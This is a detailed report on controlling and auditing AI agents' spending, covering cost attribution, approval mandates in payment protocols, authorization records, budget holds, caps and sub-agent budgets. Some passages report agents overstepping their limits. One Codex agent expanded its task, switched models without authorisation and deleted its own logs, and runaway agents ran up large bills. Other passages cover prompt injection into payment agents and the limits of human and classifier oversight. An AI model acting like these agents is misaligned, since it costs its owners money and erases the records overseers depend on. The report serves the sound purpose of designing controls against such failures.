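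Errors can be just as hard to explain. The forum thread *GPT-5.6* concerns a Codex session that made 25,000 calls, produced no results and reinitialised itself 76 times. The user had kept and analysed the original logs but still had to ask OpenAI whether logging out and back in could replay old work, and whether a session could keep running on the company's servers after the desktop app crashed. The logs recorded the calls, but the cause may lie in systems the user can't see.

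In some cases the instructions are unreadable or gone. In June 2026, Codex began encrypting the messages between agents in one of its multi-agent modes. A user, ignatremizov, reported in *Regression* that this change had removed the readable audit trail of sub-agents' tasks. Cross (2026) reports second-hand, in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, that a Codex agent started 826 child tasks from one prompt on 10 July, used an estimated $78,000 of tokens and deleted most of its own logs.

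### Dividing a shared bill

Even when every call has a name attached, some costs belong to more than one task, such as those of an orchestrating agent, which plans work and hands it out to others. cybertronai's *Cost Rollup* breaks down a bill of $3,878.59 for one orchestrator and 58 workers. The text the models wrote accounted for 20.5% of the bill, and nearly 80% went on storing text in the provider's cache and reading it back.

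When tasks share cached text, the cost of each can depend on which runs first. On that bill, storing a million tokens for an hour cost $30 and reading a million cost $1.50. If two tasks use the same 100,000 tokens of instructions at those prices, the first is charged $3.00 for storing them and the second 15 cents for reading them. It seems unfair to charge the first task twenty times as much for starting a few minutes earlier, so a firm might pool both amounts and divide the total between the tasks.

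Suppose an orchestrator runs the rent job alongside a second one, which summarises leases for the firm's lawyers. The rent job makes 4,000 model calls for $40, as before. The lease job makes 1,000 longer calls for $60. The orchestrator's planning and the common instructions cost another $20. The firm can divide that with a simple formula:

> a task's share = shared cost × (the task's measure / the total of that measure)

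The answer depends on the measure. Here are the results for the number of calls and for direct cost:

| | Rent job | Lease job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | $40 | $60 | $100 |
| Shared cost, divided by number of calls | $16 | $4 | $20 |
| **Full cost, first rule** | **$56** | **$64** | **$120** |
| Shared cost, divided by direct cost | $8 | $12 | $20 |
| **Full cost, second rule** | **$48** | **$72** | **$120** |

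If the rent job has $50 to spend on models, it is $6 over budget by the first rule and $2 under budget by the second. Splitting the shared $20 by number of calls makes sense if the orchestrator does about the same work for each call, while splitting it by direct cost is better if expensive jobs also need more planning. The record should keep the $20 separate from the direct costs and state the rule used to split it, so that someone who disagrees can redo the division.

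Who pays for a retry should depend on its cause. If the rent agent sends a malformed request and has to repeat it, the rent job should pay for both attempts. If the provider's service was down, the extra cost could go into the shared pool. Waiting can also be expensive when an agent keeps checking whether something has finished and rereads its whole context each time. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* examined an archive of 3,808 Codex sessions and found that 52 sessions in a mode prone to this had used half of all input tokens. Dividing the input bill equally among sessions would have charged those 52 for about 1.4% of it.

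A sub-agent's spending can also depend on the conversation that launched it. In the forum thread *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, a Codex user compared two similar runs. One launched 360 sub-agents from a long conversation, and the other launched 352 from a new session. The first used 2.6 times as much. The user attributed this to each sub-agent first reading the parent's history. A report that charged the difference to the sub-agents would make their tasks look wasteful, when the waste came from launching them from the long conversation.

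### When someone else has the key

When a thief uses a copied key, the bill goes to the rightful holder. Every line of that bill may be accurate without showing that a stranger made the calls.

*Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports findings from Google's threat researchers and Mandiant, a security firm that responded to several thefts of AI access in 2026. In some cases the charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and in some attacks the bill reached as much as $1 million before the attackers lost access. One attacker made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in token costs.

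A firm that suspects theft can look for calls on the bill that none of its agents logged, but those calls might still be its own. The Codex developer's 1,917 requests came from the developer's own agent, yet they were missing from its request log. Giving each agent its own key would narrow the search, and the provider may have other evidence, such as the network addresses the calls came from.

Kasselman and colleagues describe an alternative to static keys, in which the agent signs a proof for each request with a private key that it never sends. A thief who copies only the token can't produce this proof. Someone who takes over the agent still can, and the record will then correctly identify the agent but contain no information about the intruder.

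### Who has to pay

If the buying agent orders a $900 file when Ruth had authorised only $120, the firm may still owe the seller $900. This can be true even when the token chain is complete and everyone agrees on which agent placed the order and that it exceeded its authority.

The reason is a doctrine in agency law, the law on when one party's acts bind another. South and colleagues explain that under "apparent authority", a principal can be responsible for an act that a reasonable outsider would think the agent had permission to perform, even if the principal never gave that permission. This spares sellers from investigating every buyer's employee. A seller who could easily have read the $120 limit in the token might have a weaker claim, and South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegation reduces the need to rely on appearances. But they are also uncertain how courts will adapt these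 doctrines to AI agents, since ideas such as intent and consent are hard to apply to software.

Their main example is Air Canada, which argued that it was not liable for information its online chatbot had given. The airline knew exactly which system had produced the information, but it still lost the case because the chatbot was part of its own digital infrastructure.

Other rules depend on how the parties dealt with errors. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted, two parties can agree on a security procedure for catching mistakes. If one party misses an error because it didn't follow the procedure, the other may be able to avoid the consequences. The act can also protect an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with an electronic agent that offers no way to correct it. If Ruth's agent were selling instead of buying, this rule could protect its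 customer.

Contracts can matter more than knowing which agent spent the money. The Codex developer had identified the session, the scripts and the key. OpenAI's support staff confirmed that such scripts run up charges separate from the subscription, then closed the case without compensation, citing the terms of use. Google's support gave the same answer about the other key.

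## Approval before the spending

The Codex developer traced the $453 to one session and still had to pay it. On an expense report, the manager's decision also comes after the purchase, but it still limits spending because the employee's own money is at stake. By signing for the engineer's $430 hotel stay in Denver, the manager confirms that the trip had a business reason, charges it to the department's budget and lets the accounts clerk pay her. She knows when she books that she will need that signature, so she has a good reason not to take the $900 suite.

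Approving an agent's purchase afterward releases no money, because the seller has already been paid. The manager's decision has to come before the purchase to have any effect, as it does when a firm issues a purchase order. The manager then has less information, since there is no bill yet and perhaps no chosen seller, so it matters exactly what the approval covers.

### Forms of consent

A principal can approve one purchase, a batch of purchases, a budget, or a purpose with conditions. In the property firm's rent job, these could look as follows:

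| Form of consent | What the person approves | What the agent still decides |
|---|---|---|
| One purchase | The 2026 rent file from this seller, single-user licence, no renewal, $120 | When to place the order |
| Batch | Three city files, each with its seller, terms and price | The order in which to buy them |
| Budget | Up to $60 on model calls today | How many calls to make, and what for |
| Purpose with conditions | One file of 2026 rents from either of two sellers, at most $120, by Friday | Which qualifying file to buy |

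Unlike a batch, which lists known items, a budget covers items that nobody has chosen yet. People usually instruct each other by giving a purpose with conditions, such as "find me a flight to Denver under $500". Such instructions are hard to check because software can compare a fare with $500 but can't easily tell whether the flight suits the trip.

The payments company Stripe began with single purchases for consumers. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes an agent sending a spending request, with an explanation, to Link, Stripe's digital wallet. The agent receives a one-time card or payment token only after the person reviews the request there. Stripe plans to let people set limits within which an agent can spend without asking.

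### What an agent card can specify

Cards for businesses already allow broader consent. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* gives examples in which a company restricts the card of an agent that books travel to airlines and hotels, and limits another card to $100 per purchase and $1,000 per month. The company can also issue a single-use card. Ramp ties each of its agent cards to one agent and one transaction, and the agent inherits the approval chain of the employee who issued the card. Mercury's agents can't raise their own limits. As PYMNTS points out, an employee can ask for an exception, but an agent's card is declined.

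Stripe also lets a company decide on each purchase as it happens. When an agent tries to pay, Stripe sends the company's software the amount, the seller's name and category, and any labels the company attached to the card, such as the agent's name, the order number and the permitted seller. The software has two seconds by default to approve or decline, after which the card's standing rules apply. No manager can answer that quickly, so the company has to give the software the manager's decision beforehand.

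The permitted seller in that example is only a label, so the company's own software has to compare it with the name of the business asking for payment.

### A cheaper quote from the wrong seller

Suppose Ruth's manager approves the rent file from the firm's usual data seller for $120. The agent finds what looks like the same file elsewhere for $90 and buys it. The purchase is under the limit, but nobody approved it. PYMNTS describes a similar case, in which a company approves a renewal with a named supplier and the approval doesn't cover a cheaper quote from another seller.

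A limit is one condition, and an authority is several:

> limit: amount ≤ maximum
>
> authority: amount ≤ maximum, and approved seller, and approved item and terms, and approved dates, and approved purpose

The manager may have approved the usual seller for reasons other than price. The firm might have checked that the seller has the right to sell the data, or might only know that the seller exists. Anyone running a fake shop can offer the lowest quote. Finance departments guard against this risk when human staff make payments. In a survey that PYMNTS cites, 57% of chief financial officers required two approvals or a confirming call for outgoing payments. In a separate study, 61% of firms reserved real-time identity checks for high-value or high-risk payments, so a $90 order may not get one.

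A Stripe card would stop the purchase if the company's software compared the seller's name with the label. But if that software missed the two-second deadline, and the standing rules covered only category and amount, the payment would probably go through. Declining isn't ideal either, because the $90 file may be good, so the agent needs a way to take the quote back to the manager.

Merchants, card issuers and networks usually can't check whether a purchase was approved, because they don't know what the agent had permission to buy. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that they don't routinely exchange this information. EMVCo, which manages technical standards for card payments, is developing a framework to give them access to it.

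### Mandates in Google's payment protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) sends proof of permission along with the payment. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for sign-in standards. *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies the current version, in which the permissions are signed documents called mandates.

A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the credential provider (the company that supplies the payment details), the seller's payment processor and sometimes the card network. An open mandate of either kind sets conditions, while a closed one authorises one finished order.

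If Ruth is present at the time of purchase, she sees the exact order and approves closed mandates for it. If she wants the agent to buy the file while she is away, the process is longer:

1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate, and repeats back to her what it thinks she wants.
2. A "trusted surface", which could be a screen in a banking app, shows her the conditions and verifies her identity, for instance with a fingerprint. This screen must run on ordinary code, without a language model.
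3. When she consents, the trusted surface signs both mandates. They include the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them, and AP2 recommends the shortest practical expiry time.
4. The agent puts together an order with the seller, who signs it. This fixes the contents and the price.
5. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the seller's signed order, so neither works for a different one.
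6. The credential provider checks the payment against Ruth's conditions and releases a payment token.
7. The seller checks the order against her conditions and starts the payment. The seller's processor checks the payment mandate as well, and both return signed receipts.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines ten conditions for open mandates. The right-hand column applies them to the rent file.

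| Condition | Mandate | For the rent file |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed merchants | Checkout | Either of two named sellers |
| Line items | Checkout | One file, from a list of acceptable product numbers |
| Allowed payees | Payment | The same two sellers |
| Allowed payment instruments | Payment | The firm's data card |
| Allowed payment initiation providers | Payment | No restriction |
| Amount range | Payment | At most $120 |
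| Recurrence | Payment | None, though a monthly file could allow 12 payments |
| Budget | Payment | None, or $1,440 in total for the monthly file |
| Execution date | Payment | By Friday |
| Reference | Payment | Valid only with the open checkout mandate Ruth signed |

A $90 file from a third seller would meet the amount condition but fail the merchant condition, so the seller should refuse the order.

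Some requests are harder to put in this form. In one of AP2's examples, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price is easy to check, but "close to the main stage" has to become a list of acceptable tickets. A seller who isn't sure an order matches the request can require the user to come back and confirm.

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text takes control of an agent, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. Signed conditions limit the damage, so a manipulated agent could buy the worse of two permitted files but not a $900 one. However, the agent drafts the conditions, so this protection depends on Ruth reading them before she consents.

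AP2 has other weak points. An agent must not use an open mandate for a second order unless it has received a rejection of the first, but payment companies don't have to refuse overlapping orders. Making refusal optional is odd in a design that doesn't trust the agent. AP2 also allows the agent's provider to sign in place of the user, in which case the parties checking the mandate rely on a list of trusted providers. The signature then proves only that the provider vouches for Ruth's consent, which is weaker evidence than her own signature.

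### A yes in the chat window

Many agents ask for approval in their own chat window, but a click there is much weaker evidence of approval than a grant from an authorization server. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows why with an invented case. A firm states that "a person approves every external email". On 6 March, its document agent sends an email with an attachment to an outside address. The email is labelled tx-23. The agent's log contains a confirmation under user Alvarez's account, and the mail gateway records the delivery, but the firm's authorization server has no grant for the email.

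The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant beforehand, and the grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash. If the server's log is complete, tx-23 broke the policy, regardless of what Alvarez clicked. An earlier email, tx-19, complied. At 10:02:11 the server recorded Alvarez's approval of a grant for its recipient and attachment, and the gateway recorded a matching delivery four seconds later.

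The same thing can happen with a purchase. Suppose the rent agent's chat window asks "Buy the rent file?" and Ruth clicks yes. The agent then pays $1,200 for a ten-user licence that renews every year. Its log shows her confirmation and the seller's books show the sale, but the question didn't mention the price, the licence or the renewal. Also, the agent's own software recorded the question and her answer. If the authorization server had issued a grant for a single-user licence at $120 without renewal, the $1,200 order would not have matched it.

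Zhao's authorization condition addresses both faults. Where a policy requires a person to approve each action, a record that the agent's side did not produce must show the approval, and the approval must cover the arguments that determine the action's effect. For an email, these include the recipient and the attachment. For a purchase, they would be the seller, item, quantity, price and terms.

Zhao proves that the condition is necessary by comparing two possible histories that leave the same records. Ruth approved this exact order in one history but not in the other. Both histories fit the evidence if only the agent's side recorded the approval, or if the outside record left out the price. An auditor then can't confirm that she approved the order, even if the agent was honest.

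The AIMS draft likewise states that local confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". According to API Evangelist, a site about software interfaces, the agent must turn the confirmation into a real authorization event before it accesses the protected resource. However, Zhao notes that the draft's minimum audit fields omit arguments such as the recipient.

Even a properly granted approval doesn't show what the person understood. The proof also assumes that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account's holder. An agent working in Ruth's signed-in browser might be able to press the approval button itself, so asking her on a separate device would be safer.

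### Signed for 2, spent 8

A manager who gives an agent some discretion can approve one amount of spending and end up with another. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026) gives an example in which two agents share a budget of 10, and their supervisor will approve only a total of 5 or less.

1. The first agent spends 2, and the second receives permission to act alone. The supervisor signs.
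2. The second agent spends 6. The software coordinating the team checks that 2 + 6 is within 10 and accepts the spending without asking the supervisor.
3. The supervisor withdraws all permission to act alone. The total stays at 8, and the last signature is still for 2.

Nobody broke a rule. The supervisor would have refused to sign for 8, but accepted any total up to 10 by letting the second agent act alone:

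> possible total = amount signed for + room left under the cap = 2 + 8 = 10

A supervisor should therefore judge a delegation by its cap, because the amount spent so far is a poor guide to later spending. If the supervisor will accept at most 5, the shared cap should be 5, or the second agent should have its own cap of 3. The spending record should also show the last approved total next to the current one, because a reader who saw only the signature would think the team had spent 2.

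### Purchases just under the threshold

Suppose a firm requires a manager's approval for anything over $500. An employee who wants to buy a $900 item without asking may persuade the seller to send two $450 bills. An agent can also split a purchase, without meaning to evade the rule. It might buy rent data city by city because the seller's ordering tool accepts one city at a time, or try smaller orders after the card declines a large one.

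The Stripe card with limits of $100 per purchase and $1,000 per month would decline a single $300 order but allow three $100 orders. With three such cards, the agent could spend $3,000 a month. Stripe lets companies prevent this by setting a limit across all of a cardholder's cards.

Separate budgets for each seller create a similar problem. An agent with a $100 budget for each of three sellers can spend $300. Adding two more sellers raises the total to $500, although nobody has changed an approved amount. The payments company Dakota therefore requires a rule to have a ceiling on the total amount or number of payments before anyone can add a payee to it. Replacing one payee with another counts as an addition, because the new payee starts with an unused budget.

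An approval threshold works better when it applies to a whole task rather than a single payment. The manager could require approval once data purchases for the rent job reach a total of $100, however many orders the agent places. The total has to come from a system that records purchases across all of the agent's cards and sellers.

### Every item or a whole batch

Asking a person to approve every item would close many of these gaps if people read every request. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of the requests.

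Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But in a test with dangerous commands, human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to the software site Hyrax's report on Anthropic's data. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. So a person asked to approve a long series of small purchases may provide very little protection by the end, even though the log contains a human decision for each one.

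Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and approve single requests by reflex. This is plausible, but people may also reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, so the 39% doesn't show that they notice more dangers. Anthropic's figures also concern computer commands, and people may take more care when a request involves spending money.

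Zhao also favours batch approval, as long as the grant stays specific. In the email case, one grant may list several documents for one recipient, each with its own hash, so the person approves once and an auditor can still check each email. A budget doesn't allow this check, because it doesn't list the purchases.

The rent job involves 4,311 actions, but Ruth and her manager could reasonably approve it with three grants. The dataset should have its own grant because it involves a seller and licence terms. The model calls can share a budget, and the 310 storage operations need one grant limited to the rents folder. A new seller, a subscription or a running server should require a new request, even for a small amount.

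### Separation of duties

In a finance department, one person usually adds a new supplier to the system, another approves the invoice and a third releases the payment. A dishonest employee therefore needs an accomplice to pay a fake company. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can't Break* (2026) warns that an agent with all three powers can undo controls developed over decades, because a single identity then handles every step. An attacker who hid instructions in a single invoice might get the agent to create a supplier, approve its bill and pay it.

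A firm could divide the work among three agents, which helps if each has its own credentials and can't do the others' jobs. But three agents that run on the same model and read the same invoice may all fall for the same trick. Three clerks could too, but that is less likely.

There is a good case for letting one agent review another's purchases, because a tired manager is unlikely to do as well as an automated classifier. In Anthropic's test, a classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its performance didn't decline as sessions grew longer.

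But being able to spot a bad purchase doesn't give an agent the right to approve a good one. Ruth's manager can commit the firm's money because the firm gave the manager that power, and a second agent has only the authority somebody delegated to it. In Zhao's example, the policy doesn't count grants that an agent obtains on its own behalf. AP2 keeps language models off the user's consent screen, and its current version doesn't cover one shopping agent passing a mandate to another.

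A sensible arrangement lets a reviewing agent refuse any purchase or refer it to a person, but approve only purchases within a grant that a person has already signed. The grant also needs a cap that limits spending even when the reviewer is wrong, as Anthropic's classifier was when it let 116 dangerous commands through.

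## Limits that act at machine speed

A global financial services company used an AI agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounts. The agent found a corrupted empty value in the ledger, and the tool it called to format the record failed. It kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000. Because the agent could write directly to the company's billing databases, it also disrupted live transactions. The incident did not involve an attack. These details come from Churchill (2026), *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, which attributes them to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026). Pogorelec (2026), *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, had covered the Mandiant report a few days earlier.

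No manager could have approved those calls one at a time. The agent made about four a second, so a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would have needed 125 hours to check that one hour of work. A threshold for single purchases wouldn't have helped either, because the average call cost about $3.33.

A person can still decide beforehand how much the agent may spend. Software then has to apply that decision to each call.

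### Spending rate and delay

If an agent spends at a steady rate, the loss from a runaway is easy to estimate:

> loss = spending rate × delay until the agent stops

The delay has several parts. The spending has to show up somewhere, someone or something has to react, and the order to stop has to take effect. At $50,000 an hour, the accounting agent spent about $13.89 a second, so a delay of an hour costs $50,000 and a delay of ten seconds costs $139. The same delays were much cheaper for the agent that set out to scan the DN42 hobby network, whose servers averaged $272 an hour:

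| Delay | DN42 agent | Accounting agent |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | $6,531 | $1,200,000, if nothing else had stopped it |
| 1 hour | $272 | $50,000 |
| 10 minutes | $45 | $8,333 |
| 10 seconds | $0.76 | $139 |

An AWS budget tool can act automatically, but InfoQ points out that it relies on delayed billing data. An alert on the activity log would have been quick enough for the DN42 agent but rather slow for the accounting agent, even if someone had been there to read it.

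A rule that blocks an action before it happens has no such delay. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends blocking expensive server types in any account an agent uses, and argues that an agent limited to small servers "caps its own damage". This holds for a single launch, but the DN42 agent kept reapplying its setup template. An agent that does this with small servers can eventually run up a large bill too, so the account also needs a limit on total spending.

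### Setting money aside before a call

When the engineer checked in to her Denver hotel, the clerk may well have put a hold of, say, $500 on her credit card. She had paid nothing yet, but she could no longer spend that $500 elsewhere. At checkout, the $430 bill replaced the hold.

An agent's budget can work in the same way:

1. The software estimates the most that the next call could cost.
2. In one indivisible operation, it adds this estimate to the money already spent and the money on hold for other calls. If the total is within the limit, it places a hold for the estimate. Otherwise it refuses the call.
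3. The agent makes the call.
4. The software settles the call by recording its actual cost as spent, and releases the hold.

The test in the second step is:

> spent + held + estimate ≤ limit

Suppose the limit is $100, the agent has spent $80, and two of its sub-agents each try to make a $15 call at the same moment. If the software only compares past spending with the limit, both calls pass, because neither has cost anything yet.

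| | Without holds | With holds |
|---|---|---|
| First call | $80 + $15 = $95, allowed | $80 + $0 + $15 = $95, allowed |
| Second call | $80 + $15 = $95, allowed | $80 + $15 + $15 = $110, refused |
| Total spent | $110 | $95 |

The overspending grows with the number of simultaneous calls. Fifty would bring the total to $830, even though each call passed its check. A looser check is enough for a company card because an employee rarely buys two things in the same second, but sub-agents working in parallel do so constantly.

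Holds fail in the same way if the check and the hold are separate operations, because a second call can read the total before the first call's hold is added to it. A database can prevent this by locking the budget record until the first call has finished with it. Step 4 needs the same protection. If the software releases the $15 hold a moment before it records the $15 cost, another call can be approved against money already spent. A firm whose agents run on several servers can either keep one shared record or divide the money beforehand, for example by giving each of four servers $25 of the $100.

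A hold can also reserve part of a quota. In the property firm's busy hour, the data team could have set aside 6,500 of its 10,000 model calls for the program that reads invoices. That would have left the rent agent 3,500 calls, and its last 500 listings, rather than 500 invoices, would have waited until eleven.

### When nobody knows the final cost

Each of the rent agent's model calls costs about a cent but could cost as much as $0.054, so the software holds that amount until the call settles. If the agent makes its calls one at a time, a $60 budget for model calls is enough, because each hold shrinks to about a cent before the next call begins. But if it sends all 4,000 at once, the holds use up the $60 after 1,111 calls and the software refuses the rest, although the job would have cost only about $40. It is better to queue the remaining calls and let them through as earlier ones settle.

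A tighter output limit makes the holds smaller. If the agent allows 1,000 tokens of output per call instead of 4,000, the maximum cost per call falls to $0.024 and 2,500 calls can run at once. But if a listing needs a longer answer, the answer gets cut off and the firm still pays for it.

The firm could also hold one cent per call, the typical cost, instead of the maximum. All 4,000 calls would fit easily, but the $60 would no longer be a hard cap, since the calls could in theory cost $216. That risk may be reasonable for cheap calls whose costs hardly vary.

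Some calls have no maximum cost. If a model can run paid web searches without a limit, no hold is certain to cover them, so the request should cap the number of searches. A running server has no fixed total cost either, but the software can hold the cost of one hour and renew the hold every hour. With a budget of $500, servers that cost $272 an hour could run for one hour but not two, because two hours would cost $544. Something other than the agent then has to shut the servers down, since the agent may try to keep them running.

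The actual cost is sometimes higher than the hold, for instance because a seller adds a fee. The software should record the true amount rather than trim the entry to fit the budget. If this takes the total over the limit, the software should refuse further calls.

### Lost answers and retries

The data seller's website might stop responding just after the rent agent submits its $120 order. If the software releases the hold and the order did go through, the budget shows $120 that the firm no longer has. If it keeps the hold and the order failed, the agent can't spend $120 that the firm still has. Keeping the hold is safer until the seller's system confirms what happened. The software should also flag any hold that stays open too long, because otherwise a few crashes could leave the whole budget on hold even though nothing was bought.

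The agent will probably try again. It can do so safely by sending an idempotency key, a unique identifier that stays the same every time it retries one purchase. When the seller's system receives a key it has already processed, it returns the original result instead of selling a second file. The retry should also use the original hold. A second hold would bring the total to $240, over the $200 budget, and the firm's own software would refuse a harmless retry.

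The harness should create the key and store it before the first attempt. If the model generated the key instead, it might produce a new one on a retry because the first attempt was no longer in its context or because it had reworded the order slightly. The seller would then have no way to recognise the duplicate.

These keys would probably not have saved the financial company much, because its agent wasn't resending a request whose answer had been lost. As Churchill describes it, the agent treated the failure as a reason to try harder, and each attempted correction set off new paid calls. A better remedy is to limit attempts, so that after three failures, say, the agent stops and passes the record to a person.

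### The APEX experiment

There is little research on how spending limits for agents perform. *APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, April 2026) reports one of the few experiments, using a small system built to charge agents for data. The system combines HTTP 402, the web's status code for "payment required", with a simulated version of UPI, India's instant payment network. An agent asks for data and receives a price and a reference number. It submits a payment, and the system checks the amount against limits of $10 per request and $100 per day. If the payment passes, the agent gets a signed token that it can exchange for the data once.

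Uddin and colleagues compared three versions of the system (free access, payment without spending limits, and payment with them) and ran each version through six scenarios twice. In the two attack scenarios, the system blocked all 20 attempts to reuse a token and all 20 invalid tokens, with or without the spending limits. Repeating a payment with the same idempotency key returned the original token in all ten tests.

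The limits reduced total spending by 27.3%, from $550 to $400, but this figure depends heavily on how many requests the experimenters chose to send. Each request cost $10. The normal-use scenario had 20 requests per trial, so the daily limit cut its spending from $200 to $100. The overspending scenario had 15, so its spending fell from $150 to $100. Spending in the other four scenarios did not change. If the normal-use scenario had included 40 requests, the same limit would have saved 47%. The experiment shows that the limit worked as designed, but the 27.3% figure does not predict how much a firm would save.

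The abstract's success rate of 52.8% "for legitimate requests" is misleading because it is the simple average of the success rates in all six scenarios, including the two attacks, where no request should succeed. In the other four scenarios, 60 of 90 requests (67%) succeeded.

Neither percentage measures whether the system refused the right requests. It accepted requests in order of arrival until the money ran out, so in the normal scenario the first ten went through and the next ten failed, though nothing was wrong with them. If an agent wasted its first ten requests in a loop and then made a useful one, APEX would pay for the loop and refuse the useful request. To test this, the experimenters would have needed to label requests as useful or wasteful in advance and count the refusals in each group. Uddin and colleagues give a formula for choosing the most useful set of requests that fits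 the budget, which is their ideal, but the system they built enforces only the budget.

APEX also has no holds. It counts a payment towards the day's total only once it has settled, and its walkthrough lists the budget check and the settlement as separate steps. Uddin and colleagues offer a proof that spending can't exceed the budget, but it assumes that each check takes account of every payment accepted so far. If $90 of a $100 daily budget had been spent, two simultaneous $10 payments might both pass and bring the total to $110. None of the six scenarios tests this, and the paper leaves behaviour under concurrency to future work.

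The results on speed are more encouraging. In the normal scenario, a request took 87 milliseconds on average with payment and limits, and 8 milliseconds with free access. The tests used one machine and simulated payments, and half of the requests were refusals, which are quicker. Even so, payment without limits took 107 milliseconds in the same scenario, so the budget check can't have added much.

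### Caps, alerts, rate limits and refills

Services use words such as "budget" and "limit" for controls that do very different things.

| Control | What happens at the set figure | Effect on a runaway agent |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Somebody gets a message | None until they act on it |
| Rate limit | Further calls wait for the next period | Slower spending, with no limit on the total |
| Hard cap | The service refuses further spending | Spending stops |
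| Automatic refill | The service charges the owner's card for more | Spending continues |

Jesse Davies, an AI consultant in Australia, set a budget of A$10 (about $7) on a Google Cloud account. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget*, an attacker found an old service Davies had published and sent more than 60,000 requests through it overnight. The budget only triggered an alert, and by the time the alert reached Davies in the morning, Google had already charged A$10,000 to the card. Another A$15,000 followed while Davies was talking to Google support. The final bill was about $18,400, roughly 2,600 times the budget, though Google seems to have waived it.

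The account had a spending limit of about $1,400. But when the attacker's spending reached half of that, Google automatically moved the account to a higher tier, where the cap was at least ten times as high. Tom's Hardware suggests that this feature exists to help services grow, which makes sense for a business with a sudden rush of customers. A runaway program looks much the same on a bill, though. A cap that rises with spending isn't a hard cap, and only the owner should be able to raise it.

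A prepaid balance limits spending only if it can run out. Fortune (2026) reported that Jenkins, the chief executive of the software company Maxio, paid for his AI sessions from a token wallet that added $1,000 from his card whenever it was empty. He noticed only when he saw the total. Many of his staff have limits and need approval to exceed them, but he had none. He blamed much of the waste on the choice of model and on conversations that drifted, and said that often "it's the agent's own mistakes that's burning your money".

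At the accounting agent's speed, a $1,000 wallet would have emptied every 72 seconds and refilled about 50 times in the hour. Office petty cash has a better safeguard, because the keeper must hand in receipts for the money spent before each refill, and someone checks them. An agent's wallet could follow the same rule, or at least limit the number of refills per day.

Rate limits are most useful for giving people time to catch a problem. If the accounting agent had been limited to ten calls a minute, it would have spent about $2,000 in the hour instead of $50,000. Left running at that rate for a day, it would still have spent $48,000. A rate limit also doesn't control the price of each call, so an agent that switches to a more expensive model can spend more without making calls any faster. Churchill therefore recommends limiting both total spending and the rate of calls, and checking both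 limits before each paid action. If the agent had stopped at its 200th call, the bill would have been about $670.

Kelly, on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, argues for capping each run of an agent instead of an account or API key. An account that serves twenty jobs needs a cap high enough for all twenty, so one runaway job can spend the money meant for the other nineteen, and all twenty stop when the account reaches its cap. The account still needs its own cap, though, because an agent that restarts after each refusal would get a new budget every time.

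### Stopping in the middle of a task

A hard cap can be expensive too. If the rent agent reaches its cap after 3,000 of its 4,000 listings, the firm has spent $30 on model calls and may have no usable comparison. An agent that stops between two linked changes to a ledger could leave the books out of balance, and fixing them may cost more than the next call would have.

How the software stops the agent matters. *Anatomy of an Agent Failure*, a post-mortem on a system of agents that could start other agents, describes a change to the system's emergency procedure. Staff used to send the running processes a termination signal and hope they would clean up after themselves. Now a single command tells every agent working on a request to stop, cancels the calls in progress, saves partial results and sends the user an explanation. The post-mortem also recommends practising the procedure, because a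 kill switch nobody has ever used probably doesn't work.

The provider may still charge for text the model produced before the call was cancelled, so the hold should stay in place until the provider reports the actual amount.

Stopping an agent doesn't end its commitments either, so a cap on the DN42 agent would have left its servers running. Revoking its credential might have made things worse, because the agent could then not have deleted the servers. The firm can hold back part of the budget for cleanup, for example by letting an agent with $100 spend $90 on its work and use the last $10 only to save results and shut things down. For servers, it is safer to have separate software with its own credential do the shutdown.

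When an agent reaches its cap, somebody has to decide whether to give it more money. That decision should depend on what the rest of the job would cost and what the finished job is worth, not on how much has already been spent. The rent agent could report that it has 1,000 listings left at a cent each, and most managers would approve another $10. The accounting agent had made thousands of calls without correcting one record, so nobody could estimate how many more it needed. A request for more money should therefore include the progress so far, preferably as a count that the manager can check.

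Caps that are too low bring back approval fatigue, because managers get requests for more money all day. If a job normally costs $40, a cap of $60 leaves room for ordinary variation and still stops an agent stuck in a loop fairly early.

### Budgets for sub-agents

Cross reports that the Codex agent which started 826 child tasks from one prompt had no spending cap and set off no alerts. Its job was to check a user interface, but it expanded the job to include servers, logins and the software's release, and switched to a newer model without authorisation.

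A cap on each child would have done very little. The estimated $78,000 works out at about $94 per child task, so with a limit of $100 each, the 826 tasks could still have spent $82,600. The children's budgets have to come out of the parent's:

> parent's own spending + spending by finished children + budgets of running children ≤ parent's budget

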